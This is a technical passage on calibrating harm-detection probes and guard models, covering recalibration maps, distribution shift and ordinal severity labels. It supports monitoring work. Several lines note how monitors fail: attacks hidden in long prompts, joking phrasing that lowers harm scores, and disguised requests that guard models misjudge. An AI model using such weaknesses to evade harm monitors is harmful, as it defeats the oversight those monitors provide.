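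The covariance probe was better calibrated than the attention probe and is more complex. For each token, it computes two sets of 64 weighted sums of the activation and multiplies each sum in the first set by each sum in the second. It then averages the resulting 4,096 products over all tokens and applies a linear layer to the averages. For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, this takes about 530,000 trainable parameters, roughly 65 times as many as the attention probe's 8,200 or so. The covariance probe may be better calibrated because it averages over all tokens, which may reduce noise, whereas an attention probe can base its score on only a few. The study did not test this explanation.

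#### Stopping rules and penalties

Sarfati and colleagues saved the version of each probe with the lowest validation loss. They credit this rule with producing calibrated scores that needed no temperature scaling. The rule should help, since inflated logits raise validation loss, but the attention probes they trained under the same rule were still overconfident.

The strength of the penalty on the weights can change a probe's calibration while barely changing its AUROC. Quaremba and colleagues varied the penalty by a factor of 1,000 for probes that average their scores over all layers. The AUROC changed by at most 0.002 on four difficult writing tasks, and they conclude that the direction of the weights is stable. These AUROCs alone would therefore give a developer almost no basis for choosing a penalty.

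### New kinds of text

Calibration usually gets worse when the test data differ from the training data. The forecasting probe's ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.064 on sports questions and to 0.140 on questions from the news outlet Al Jazeera. The probe was still better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, which had errors of 0.089 and 0.178 on the same two sets. The probe's error rose only slightly on the sports questions, even though those prompts were about a fifth as long as the training prompts and lacked the retrieved news articles that most of them contained. How much the input visibly changes therefore doesn't reliably indicate how large the calibration error will be.

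Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on about 4,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 580 attempts at harder competition problems. They compared the original Qwen3-8B with a version trained to solve problems and state its confidence accurately. The probe on the original model had an AUROC of 0.894 and an ECE of 0.083. The probe on the retrained model ranked attempts better, with an AUROC of 0.929, but was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.143.

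Yang and colleagues found much larger errors when they applied probes trained on one subject to another. gpt-oss-20b answers about 96% of GSM8K questions correctly but only 4% of SimpleQA questions. The table shows the Brier scores of its probes, which here measure the average squared gap between the probe's score and the model's success rate on each question.

| Training questions | Brier score on GSM8K | Brier score on SimpleQA |
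|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 0.85 | 0.03 |

A Brier score of 0.86 corresponds to a typical error of 0.93. The probe trained on GSM8K must therefore have given most SimpleQA questions scores near 1, though the model almost always got them wrong. The probe trained on SimpleQA made the opposite mistake and gave most GSM8K questions scores near 0. Both errors occurred because each probe gave scores suited to the success rate in its training data.

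If an operator knew the new success rate, the base-rate correction would change the logits by about 6.4 and remove much of this error. It would not help the probe distinguish between questions it had never learned to tell apart. The operator would also have to notice that the questions had changed.

Probes did better when they were tested on a subject similar to the one they were trained on. On MATH, the gpt-oss-20b probe trained on GSM8K had a Brier score of 0.040, compared with 0.022 for the probe trained on MATH itself. Mixing subjects in the training data helped only in some cases. On MMLU, a probe trained on both TriviaQA and GSM8K beat the one trained on MMLU for gpt-oss-20b (0.082 against 0.088) but was clearly worse for Qwen3-8B (0.142 against 0.099).

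Changes in length can harm a probe's performance as much as changes in subject. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe, with a cutoff set on short prompts, missed 88% of attacks in very long ones. A similar change could also explain why the high-stakes probes underestimated the stakes. They were trained on synthetic, mostly short texts, the longest category being around 200 words, but the test sets include real medical records and conversations with many turns. McKenzie and colleagues did not isolate the effect of length or style on the curves.

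### Opposite errors at the same score

Even without a change in the data, a probe can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for particular kinds of text. Suppose a high-stakes probe gives 200 texts a score of 0.7. Half contain an alarming word such as "emergency", and the other half describe a situation in a joking tone.

| Texts | Number | High-stakes | Observed share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
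| With an alarming word | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.7 |
| In a joking tone | 100 | 90 | 90% | 0.7 |
| All | 200 | 140 | 70% | 0.7 |

On a reliability diagram, these texts form one point on the diagonal, and they add nothing to the ECE. But the score is 20 percentage points too high for the first group and 20 points too low for the second. A recalibration map can't correct this, because it gives all texts with a score of 0.7 the same new score.

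The problem does worsen the Brier score, by lowering resolution. The score is 0.21 for these texts but would be 0.17 if the probe scored the two groups at 0.5 and 0.9. An analyst can't tell from the 0.21 alone that a better probe was possible, because texts that are truly hard to judge could produce the same score.

If the analyst already suspects a word or topic, the simplest check is to draw a separate reliability diagram for the texts that contain it. If it is a single word, the analyst can also delete it and see whether the score changes more than the stakes do. McKenzie and colleagues did this with "emergency" in the question about the food delivery.

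One way to find unknown groups is to compute the label minus the score for each held-out text, then train a second model on half of the texts to predict this difference from their content. In the example, the difference averages −0.2 for texts with an alarming word and +0.2 for joking texts. The analyst then uses the second model to divide the other half of the texts into groups and measures calibration within each group. The two halves must be separate because a flexible model can find accidental groups in any small dataset.

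Errors like these can go unnoticed in real data, as they did in Shi and colleagues' pooled datasets. They are a particular concern for harm monitoring because users choose their own wording. If a joking tone lowers the score, an attacker can joke in every request, so that all of the attacker's requests fall in the group whose risk the probe underestimates.

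## Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A recalibration map replaces each of a probe's scores with a more accurate one, without retraining the probe. A developer runs the trained probe on held-out labelled texts and uses the labels to fit a function that turns the probe's logits into probabilities. The developer then applies this function to the probe's logit for each new text. Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, Platt scaling has two, and isotonic regression can assign a different value to each stretch of scores. A more flexible map can correct more kinds of error, but fitting it takes more labelled texts.

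### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks in 2017, divides every logit by a positive number T before applying the sigmoid:

p = σ(z / T)

With T = 3, a logit of 6 becomes 2, so the score falls from 0.998 to 0.88. A logit of 1.5 becomes 0.5, and the score falls from 0.82 to 0.62. Scores below 0.5 rise in the same way, and a T below 1 makes all scores more extreme.

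The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest average log score on the held-out texts. At that value,

Σ zᵢ (σ(zᵢ / T) − yᵢ) = 0

where zᵢ is the logit of text i and yᵢ is its label. This is a logistic regression with a slope of 1/T and no intercept, so a simple search finds the best value. Suppose 100 held-out texts have a logit of 4 and 80 of them are harmful, while another 100 have a logit of −4 and 20 of them are harmful. The log odds of an 80% chance are 1.39, so T = 4 / 1.39 = 2.9. The scores change from 0.98 and 0.02 to 0.80 and 0.20, which match the frequencies.

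The developer should not fit the temperature T on the probe's own training texts. If the probe classifies all of them correctly, the best-fitting T is the lowest value the search allows, which pushes the scores even closer to 0 or 1.

Temperature scaling can't correct for a changed base rate, because a logit of 0 stays at 0 whatever T is. It therefore couldn't correct the scores in the example if harmless texts became six times as common while the number of harmful texts stayed the same.

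| Logit | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful | Score after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 120 | 40% | 0.80 |
| −4 | 20 | 480 | 4% | 0.20 |

Refitting on these 700 texts gives the same T as before, 2.9, and both scores are now much too high. Correcting the higher score would require changing its logit from positive to negative, but dividing by a positive T can't change a logit's sign.

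Many papers compute ECE from a classifier's confidence in its own prediction, which would miss this error completely. That confidence is the score itself if the classifier predicts harm and 1 minus the score if it doesn't. Here it is 0.80 for every text, and the predictions are right for 560 of the 700 texts, or 80%. The ECE of the confidence is therefore 0, while the ECE of the harm score is 0.23.

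Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, measured confidence in this way for six general-purpose language models acting as content moderators. These are text classifiers, not probes. Each model read an item and chose whether to flag it, and Hu took its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. The roughly 1,400 items came from seven safety benchmarks, and about half were harmful. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, measured the ECE on the other half and repeated this for 20 random splits.

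All six models were overconfident, with best temperatures from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. Temperature scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, without changing any decision or the ranking of items by confidence.

A temperature of 9 turns a score of 0.999 into 0.68. Llama needed such a high temperature because it flagged 85% of harmless items and was right only 54% of the time, so its confidence had to be lowered almost to 0.5. Its error rates imply that about 52% of the items it flagged and 34% of those it didn't flag were harmful. Its main fault was a bias toward flagging, which temperature scaling can't reduce because it lacks the intercept that could shift the scores.

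### Platt scaling

Platt scaling adds an intercept:

p = σ(a + b·z)

John Platt proposed Platt scaling in 1999 for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose raw outputs are not probabilities. Difference-of-means probes don't output probabilities either. Platt scaling uses the same formula that defines the calibration slope and intercept, but the developer uses the fitted line to replace the scores instead of only diagnosing them.

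The developer again minimizes the log score on held-out texts, this time over both a and b. At the minimum, the average new score equals the share of harmful texts in the fitting data, so the intercept adjusts the scores to that base rate. On the 700 texts, the fit gives b = 0.35 and a = −1.79. The two scores become 0.40 and 0.04, which are exactly right. The slope is 1/2.9, as in temperature scaling, and the intercept is −log 6, which corrects the base rate for harmless texts being six times as common.

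A positive intercept could also help with the high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues, whose scores were mostly too low.

Platt scaling fits a straight line to the log odds, so it can't fully correct errors that aren't linear. If a probe is overconfident only above 0.9, for example, the best line only partly corrects the high scores and can make moderate scores worse.

The fitted line can also become too steep when harmful texts are scarce. If every harmful text in the fitting data has a higher logit than every harmless one, the data are separable and no finite slope fits best. Platt's remedy was to fit to softened labels:

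harmful: (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2)
harmless: 1 / (N₋ + 2)

Here N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of harmful and harmless texts used for fitting. With three harmful texts, the label for harm is 0.8, and with 300 it is 0.997. These softened labels make the best-fitting slope finite, and the softening matters less as the number of texts grows.

The developer should fit the line to the logits rather than to the scores between 0 and 1. A line fitted to the scores would give nearly the same result for logits of 8 and 12, although they can correspond to very different risks when harm is rare.

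### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression can fit a function of any shape, as long as a text with a higher raw score never gets a lower new score. Among all such functions, it finds the one with the lowest Brier score on the fitting data. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan proposed it for calibrating classifiers in 2002.

The usual algorithm, called pool adjacent violators, works as follows:

1. Sort the texts by raw score, and make each text a block whose value is its label, 0 or 1.
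2. Find two neighboring blocks in which the lower-scoring one has the higher value.
3. Merge them, and set the value of the merged block to the average label of its texts.
4. Repeat until the values never decrease from left to right.

Suppose six texts, in order of raw score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third label is higher than the fourth, so the algorithm merges the two into a block with a value of 0.5.

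| Text, by raw score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New score | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

One merge can lead to another. With the labels 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, the algorithm ends up merging the four middle texts into one block with a value of 0.5. A new text gets the value of the block its raw score falls in, though some software draws a sloping line between neighboring blocks.

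Four of the six new scores in the table are exactly 0 or 1, which is more extreme than any finite logit can produce. A developer who used isotonic regression to get rid of polarized scores would therefore have made them more extreme. The fit gives a score of exactly 0 to every text below the lowest-scoring harmful text in the fitting data. If those data contain k harmful texts and new traffic resembles them, a new harmful text has a 1 in k + 1 chance of scoring lower than all of them. With 19 harmful texts, the map would give about one in 20 new harmful texts a score of 0. Even one such text would make the average log score infinite. To prevent this, the developer can limit the new scores to a range that the data can support, such as 0.003 to 0.997 if each end block holds about 1,000 texts.

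The blocks also create ties. If the top block holds 5% of all traffic and reviewers have time for only 1%, they can't use the new scores to choose which texts to review. Storing the original logit with the new score solves this, because an operator can use the logit to order the texts within a block.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, applied isotonic regression to linear probes when they had very few positive examples. The probes were meant to detect when a language model names a former office-holder, such as a company's previous chief executive, even though it can recall the current one when the question includes a date. The team had 863 records for fitting the isotonic map, but only 19 were positive for the smallest of the four language models, and between 32 and 65 for the others. They describe the map for the smallest model as high-variance.

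On 1,337 test records, all four probes had an ECE below 0.02, but their AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66. Positive cases made up 2% to 7% of the records, and the maps gave most records scores near that base rate. The Brier scores, from 0.024 to 0.061, were about the same as those of a constant score equal to the base rate. The scores from the smallest model's probe were well calibrated but of almost no use, since at a cutoff of 0.15 the probe found one of 32 positive cases and raised six false alarms.

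#### The three maps on the same texts

The ten texts from the earlier example, with the polarized probe's scores, show how the maps differ.

| Texts | Share harmful | Raw score | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | | 0.290 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.200 |

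The best temperature is 4.9. Neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling can lower the middle group to 0.50, because its logit of 3.5 is much closer to the top group's 4.6 than to the bottom group's −4.6. Isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, so it matches all three frequencies. But the maps were fitted on these texts, and a frequency of 50% based on two texts gives almost no information about new ones. The more flexible map always fits its own fitting data at least as well, so the developer has to compare maps on other texts.

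#### Beta calibration and Venn-Abers prediction

Beta calibration is a compromise between Platt scaling and isotonic regression. It fits three numbers to the raw score s:

logit(p) = a·log s − b·log(1 − s) + c

If a and b are equal, the map is Platt scaling. If they differ, it can stretch low scores and compress high ones, which suits a probe that is overconfident at only one end.

Venn-Abers prediction shows how much an isotonic fit depends on a single text. For each new text, the software runs isotonic regression twice on the fitting data plus that text, labelling the text harmless the first time and harmful the second. Suppose a seventh text scores higher than the six in the example. Its new score is p₀ = 0.67 with the harmless label and p₁ = 1 with the harmful label. The wide gap indicates to the operator that there is little fitting data. A common way to combine the two values into one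 score is p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁), which gives 0.75 here, whereas ordinary isotonic regression would give exactly 1.

### Platt and isotonic regression on medical probes

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on linear probes. The probes use the activations of four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to predict whether an answer to a medical exam question is correct. They trained the probes on 800 texts in a textbook style and tested them on that style and three others, which a language model produced by rewriting the questions and answers. The activations have 2,304 to 4,096 dimensions, far more than the number of training texts, so the classes were almost certainly separable.

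The table gives the ECE for each style, averaged over the four language models.

| Style | Raw | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Platt scaling removed 60% of the error and isotonic regression about 30%. Mishra and colleagues suggest that isotonic regression overfitted, since only about 100 texts were available for fitting. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because isotonic regression did nearly as well as Platt scaling on textbook questions and fell far behind only in the other styles.

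After Platt scaling, only one of the 16 combinations of model and style had an ECE below 0.05, which the paper treats as the limit for good calibration. But the test half had only about 100 texts. At that size, with scores spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance. The remaining error of 0.135 could therefore be mostly noise, and it would take a much larger test set to tell.

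The probes' logits shift with writing style, and so does the best cutoff. For Llama-3-8B, the cutoff that maximized the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate was 0.64 on textbook questions, 0.97 on the patient style, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on the colloquial style. The cutoffs of 0.97 and 0.04 are 6.7 apart on the logit scale, almost as much as the correction for going from equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts to one harmful text in 1,000. Yet the AUROC fell only from 0.81 on textbook questions to between 0.68 and 0.73 on the other styles.

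These cutoffs are noisy because the team chose and tested each one on the same 200 texts, but similar swings occurred for all four language models. If the logits move this much, a single intercept can't suit every style. A map fitted on a mixture of styles would give scores that were too high for patients' questions and too low for colloquial ones, even if its overall ECE were small.

### What increasing maps cannot change

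Temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive slope and isotonic regression are all increasing maps. If one text has a higher logit than another, its new score is at least as high. Temperature and Platt scaling keep the order exactly, so they leave the AUROC unchanged, along with every combination of hit rate and false-alarm rate that some cutoff can achieve. Isotonic regression can create ties but can't put a lower-scoring text above a higher-scoring one. (If Platt scaling yields a negative slope, the probe ranked the fitting texts worse than chance, and the developer should discard the probe.)

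The new score is also a function of the logit alone, so it can't contain any information about harm that the logit lacks. In Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, temperature and Platt scaling change only the calibration error, because resolution depends on which texts share a score and these maps don't change that. Isotonic regression can lower resolution by giving the same score to texts that had different ones, but it can't raise resolution.

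On a medical question about the meaning of p-values, one of the probes that Mishra and colleagues tested gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 for correctness and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249. The new scores are less extreme, but the wrong answer still scores higher, as it would under any increasing map.

Shire and Kim found the same limit on a larger scale with two of their prompt-injection detectors, which are text classifiers based on the language models DeBERTa and DistilBERT. Scaling with the best temperatures, about 2.0 and 1.8, reduced the ECE of both detectors from 0.011 to 0.005. But the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts that resemble attacks or discuss security stayed at 38.3% for DeBERTa and 47.0% for DistilBERT.

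At a cutoff of 0.5, this result follows from the formula, because dividing a logit by a positive number can't change its sign. Other cutoffs don't avoid the problem. Each one is equivalent to a cutoff on the raw scores. With a temperature of 2.0, for example, a cutoff of 0.9 on the new scores flags the same texts as a cutoff of 0.988 on the raw ones. Shire and Kim tried the whole range of raw cutoffs for five trained copies of each detector. Among the cutoffs that kept the F1 score on ordinary test data at 0.95 or higher, the lowest false-alarm rates on the difficult prompts from public collections averaged 23% for DeBERTa and 28% for DistilBERT.

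The ECE gave no sign of these false alarms, either before or after scaling, because the researchers measured it on ordinary test data.

Retraining can change the order of the texts. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts with security vocabulary to the training data. DeBERTa's false alarms on difficult prompts that they had written in a similar style fell from 48% to 0.1%, but its false alarms on difficult prompts from public collections stayed at 31%. New training data can add information that a recalibration map can't, but here it helped only on prompts like the added ones.

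#### Maps that use more than the score

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning on process reward models, which estimate whether a partly finished solution to a mathematics problem will lead to the right answer. Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin. These methods often failed on competition problems harder than those used for fitting.

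Park and colleagues write that such methods work only if the scores are consistently too high or consistently too low. This is slightly too strict, since a temperature lowers high scores while raising low ones. But when the kind of problem changes, equal scores often need different corrections, which these methods can't make.

The paper's own method retrains the last layer of the reward model on observed success rates, so the correction can depend on the problem and on how far the solution has progressed. For the language model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this reduced the ECE on the harder problems from 0.508 to 0.069. On easier problems, which were closer to the fitting data, the ECE fell only from 0.110 to 0.086. Part of the large improvement was easy to achieve, because the language model solved only 14% of the harder problems and any method that lowered all the scores would have helped.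 The general maps could also have lowered all the scores, but they did worse.

A developer can get some of this benefit from a probe by fitting a separate intercept for each known group, such as each language, topic or range of text lengths. In the earlier example of texts that all scored 0.7, separate intercepts would give 0.5 to the texts with an alarming word and 0.9 to the joking ones. This changes the order of the texts, because the correction depends on the group as well as the logit. The developer has to know the groups in advance and have enough labelled texts from each.

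### Collecting data for the map

#### How many harmful texts

The number of harmful texts usually limits a map's accuracy more than the total number of texts does. A common rule of thumb is to have about 1,000 texts before using isotonic regression. Hossain and colleagues had nearly that many, with 863 records, but only 19 were positive, which was far too few to determine the shape of a curve.

The uncertainty is easy to estimate for the simplest possible map, which gives every text the same score. With k harmful and m harmless texts, the standard error of the log odds is about

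√(1/k + 1/m)

With 19 positives among 863 records, the observed rate is 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 3.4%. The standard error of the log-odds is 0.23. With 100 positives at the same rate, the interval would run from about 1.8% to 2.7%. A calibration map that also fits a slope or a curve is less certain, especially for scores far from those of most harmful texts.

With only a few dozen harmful texts, Platt scaling with softened labels is a sensible choice. Temperature scaling is also sensible if the fitting data have the same base rate as real traffic and the errors are about equal on both sides of 0.5. Isotonic regression becomes worthwhile when there are several hundred harmful texts and the reliability diagram clearly departs from the shape Platt scaling can fit.

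If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample needs about 100,000 requests to include 100 harmful ones. The developer can label fewer requests by fitting the map on a set with a larger share of harmful texts and then applying the base-rate correction to the intercept. The developer can also label all high-scoring requests but only a random 1% of the rest, and count each request in that 1% sample 100 times when fitting the map. This keeps the base rate right, but a single harmful text among the sampled low-scoring requests then has a large effect on the fit.

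#### Keeping the fitting data separate

The developer needs four sets of texts: one to train the probe, one to choose settings such as the penalty, one to fit the map and one to test the result. All texts from the same conversation should go into the same set. Hossain and colleagues divided their records by subject, such as a country or company, with 60% of the records for training, 15% for choosing settings, 10% for fitting the map and 15% for testing.

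They adopted this division after finding two errors in an earlier version of their study. Records about the same subject had appeared in both the training and test data, and the team had fitted the isotonic map on the same data they used to report results. Correcting both errors lowered the AUROC for the smallest language model from 0.60 to 0.47, which is no better than guessing.

Fitting an isotonic map on the test data can even raise the AUROC. In the example with six texts, the probe orders eight of the nine pairs of a harmful and a harmless text correctly, so the AUROC is 0.89. The map turns the remaining pair into a tie, which counts as half correct, and the AUROC rises to 0.94. This gain comes from fitting the map to the test labels and does not mean that the probe has improved.

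#### Refitting when traffic changes

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues tested how a temperature fitted on one kind of text performs on others. They studied nine guard models, which are also text classifiers rather than probes: language models trained to classify requests or responses as safe or unsafe. They fitted each temperature on XSTest, a small benchmark that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, and applied it to the rest of their 12 datasets.

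For the Llama-Guard model, the ECE on XSTest itself fell from 20.5% to 9.4%, but the average over the six other sets of requests fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%. A map fitted on the wrong data can also be worse than no map. For MD-Judge, which classifies responses, the temperature worsened calibration on all four datasets, and the average ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Attacks also change the traffic. On requests disguised to get past safety measures, a guard model called WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, while its ECE averaged 14.4% on the standard sets of requests. When it classified responses to such attacks, its ECE ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%, depending on which of ten language models wrote them. An operator who switches to a new language model should therefore expect to refit the map for any classifier that classifies its responses. If the classifier is a probe, the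 developer has to retrain it first, because the new model's activations are different.

Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. They divided the guard model's probabilities for each new text by its probabilities for a blank input, then rescaled the results to sum to 1. This is the same as subtracting the blank input's logit from each new text's logit, so it sets an intercept without data. The method lowered Llama-Guard's average ECE on requests from 28.5% to 25.8% but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

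WildGuard rated the blank input 99.5% likely to be safe, so the method added about 5.3 to the logit for "unsafe" on every text. The ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on a set of harmful requests, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on an OpenAI moderation dataset. A blank input is a poor guide to how often real requests are unsafe, and a small labelled sample would be more reliable.

A random sample of reviewed requests can show when a calibration map needs refitting. Suppose the average calibrated score over a week of traffic is 0.4%, but reviewers find 40 harmful requests in a random sample of 5,000, or 0.8%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.1%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If most scores are low, adding log 2, or about 0.7, to the intercept roughly doubles them and corrects the average. Forty harmful requests are enough for this adjustment, but too few to tell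 whether the slope has also changed.

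## Training a probe on ordered levels of harm

A recalibration map can turn a harm score into an accurate probability, but it can't add information about severity, because binary labels contain none. A developer who wants the score to reflect severity has to change the labels. Suppose annotators give each text one of four levels: 1 for harmless, 2 for minor harm, 3 for serious harm and 4 for lethal harm. These levels form an ordinal target, meaning that they rank texts by severity but don't show whether the step from 3 to 4 is larger than the step from 1 to 2.

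### Four ways to use graded labels

The simplest option is regression on the level numbers. The probe outputs its logit without a sigmoid, and training minimizes the squared difference between this output and the label. For texts with the same activation, the best output is their average level, which depends on how the developer numbered the levels. Suppose harmless texts are numbered 1, minor harm 2 and lethal harm 4. One kind of text always causes minor harm, and another is harmless nine times in ten and lethal otherwise. Their averages are 2 and 1.3, so the first kind ranks higher. If the developer numbers lethal harm 100 instead, the second average becomes 10.9 and the order reverses.

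Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* for using only the order of severity levels, because numerical severity scores for AI harms are often arbitrary or inconsistent. They cite earlier work which found that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms from AI, often gave the same incident different severity ratings.

Another option is to treat the levels as separate classes, with one weight vector per level. A softmax function then turns the four logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The probe can represent any mixture of levels, including "harmless or lethal, with nothing in between". But the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct level. If a lethal text gets a 10% probability of being lethal, the loss is the same whether the other 90% is on "serious" or on "harmless".

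Treating the levels as separate classes also requires enough examples of each, and severe harms are rare even in data that developers collect to cover them. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, graded 1,250 answers from two OpenAI models on a four-level scale. Their annotators wrote prompts to cover every level, and the team switched off content filtering, but 1,109 answers were at the lowest level and only 7 at the highest. With 8,192-dimensional activations, a separate weight vector for the highest level would have 8,192 weights to fit from 7 positive examples.

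With soft binary labels, the developer keeps the ordinary probe but replaces the labels 0 and 1 with values such as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The loss for a text with label y is −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = y. Making the weight vector longer therefore doesn't always lower the loss, as with Yang and colleagues' success rates. But a score of 2/3 could mean that serious harm is certain or that lethal harm has a two-in-three chance, and the developer has again chosen the spacing. Soft labels work better for a yes-or-no question on which annotators disagree, because the share who say yes has a single meaning.

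The cumulative model, which the statistician Peter McCullagh described in 1980, uses the order of the harm levels without assigning distances between them. It has only a few more parameters than a binary probe.

| Target | Parameters with 8,192 dimensions and four levels | Output | Use of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level numbers | 8,193 | Average level | Through the chosen numbers |
| Separate classes | 32,772 | Probability of each level | None |
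| Soft binary labels | 8,193 | One number from 0 to 1 | Through the chosen numbers |
| Cumulative model | 8,195 | Probability of each level | Built in |

### From one logit to an expected level

A cumulative probe computes one logit z from the activation, as a binary probe does, but compares it with several cutoffs. With four levels there are three cutoffs, β₁ < β₂ < β₃, and the probability that a text's level is higher than k is

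P(level > k) = σ(z − β_k)

where σ is the sigmoid function. Each cutoff works like a binary probe for "worse than level k". All three share the same weights and differ only in their bias.

Suppose the cutoffs are 0, 2 and 5, and a text has a logit of 1. The chance of any harm is σ(1) = 0.731, the chance of at least serious harm is σ(−1) = 0.269, and the chance of lethal harm is σ(−4) = 0.018. Subtracting neighboring values gives the probability of each level:

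- harmless: 1 − 0.731 = 0.269
- minor: 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462
- serious: 0.269 − 0.018 = 0.251
- lethal: 0.018

The expected level is 1 × 0.269 + 2 × 0.462 + 3 × 0.251 + 4 × 0.018 = 2.02. A quicker way to get the same result is to add 1 to the sum of the probabilities of exceeding each of the three cutoffs.

| Logit | Harmless | Minor | Serious | Lethal | Expected level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
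| −2 | 0.881 | 0.101 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.462 | 0.251 | 0.018 | 2.02 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.101 | 0.612 | 0.269 | 3.13 |

The expected level treats the steps between levels as equal, as regression does, but the developer makes that choice after training. An operator who can assign a number to how bad each level is can weight the probabilities by those numbers instead, without retraining the probe.

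Ordered labels alone don't prevent polarized scores. If some direction in activation space orders all the training texts by harm level, scaling up the weights and cutoffs together lowers the loss, as it does for a binary probe on separable data. A cumulative probe therefore also needs a penalty on its weights or softer labels.

### One direction for every cutoff

The cumulative model uses the same direction in activation space for every cutoff. It therefore assumes that the features that distinguish minor harm from none also distinguish lethal harm from serious harm, with the same weights. This may be false. Insulting language could be good evidence of minor harm but be no help in predicting whether a serious harm is lethal, which might depend on technical content.

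The assumption also means that a text with a higher chance of any harm always gets a higher chance of lethal harm, because every P(level > k) rises with z. The two earlier requests, for a cruel nickname and for help growing a pathogen, don't fit this pattern. Suppose the nickname request is a minor harm 99% of the time, the pathogen request is lethal 5% of the time, and both are otherwise harmless. With cutoffs of 0, 2 and 5, the logits that minimize the average cross-entropy over the three cutoffs are about 0.9 for the nickname request and −1.9 for the pathogen request.

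| Request | True expected level | Model's expected level | True chance of lethal harm | Model's chance of lethal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickname | 1.99 | 1.99 | 0% | 1.7% |
| Pathogen | 1.15 | 1.15 | 5% | 0.1% |

Both expected levels are correct, but the model assigns the nickname a higher probability of being lethal than the pathogen question. An operator who used the last column to look for catastrophes would therefore review the nickname first.

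A developer can test whether one direction is enough for every cutoff by training a separate binary probe for each, with labels for "worse than level 1", "worse than level 2" and so on. If one direction is enough, the probes' weight vectors should point the same way, apart from chance differences. The developer can estimate those differences by training two probes for the same cutoff on different halves of the data and measuring the angle between them. If the angle between probes for different cutoffs, also trained on different halves, is much larger, the cutoffs need different directions.

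A more practical test is to compare the log score of the cumulative probe with that of the separate probes at each cutoff, using held-out data. The developer can also fit a calibration slope for each cutoff, with z − β_k as the logit, to find where the model fails. A slope of 1 at the first cutoff and 0.4 at the last would mean that z predicts lethal harm much more weakly than the model assumes. With only a few lethal examples, though, neither test can establish whether the model holds at the last cutoff.

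If the assumption fails, the developer can keep the separate probes. Their outputs can be inconsistent, for example when a text gets a higher probability of lethal harm than of at least serious harm. The probe for the top cutoff also has very few positive examples to train on. The cumulative model handles this shortage better because texts at every level help determine its shared direction, and the rare lethal texts mainly have to determine one cutoff.

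### The ranked probability score

The ranked probability score extends the Brier score to ordered levels. For K levels,

RPS = Σ (P(level > k) − o_k)², summed over k = 1, …, K − 1

where o_k is 1 if the text's actual level is higher than k and 0 otherwise. Some papers also divide by K − 1. The score is a sum of Brier scores, one for each cutoff, so it is strictly proper too.

Suppose two probes each assign a 10% probability to the lethal level for a text that is in fact lethal, but one puts most of its probability on the serious level and the other puts most of it on the harmless level.

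| Forecast (harmless, minor, serious, lethal) | Log score | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.86 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.94 |

The second forecast is wrong at all three cutoffs. The first has squared errors of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.81, so it is badly wrong only at the last. When a forecast puts 100% on one level, the RPS equals the number of levels it is off by.

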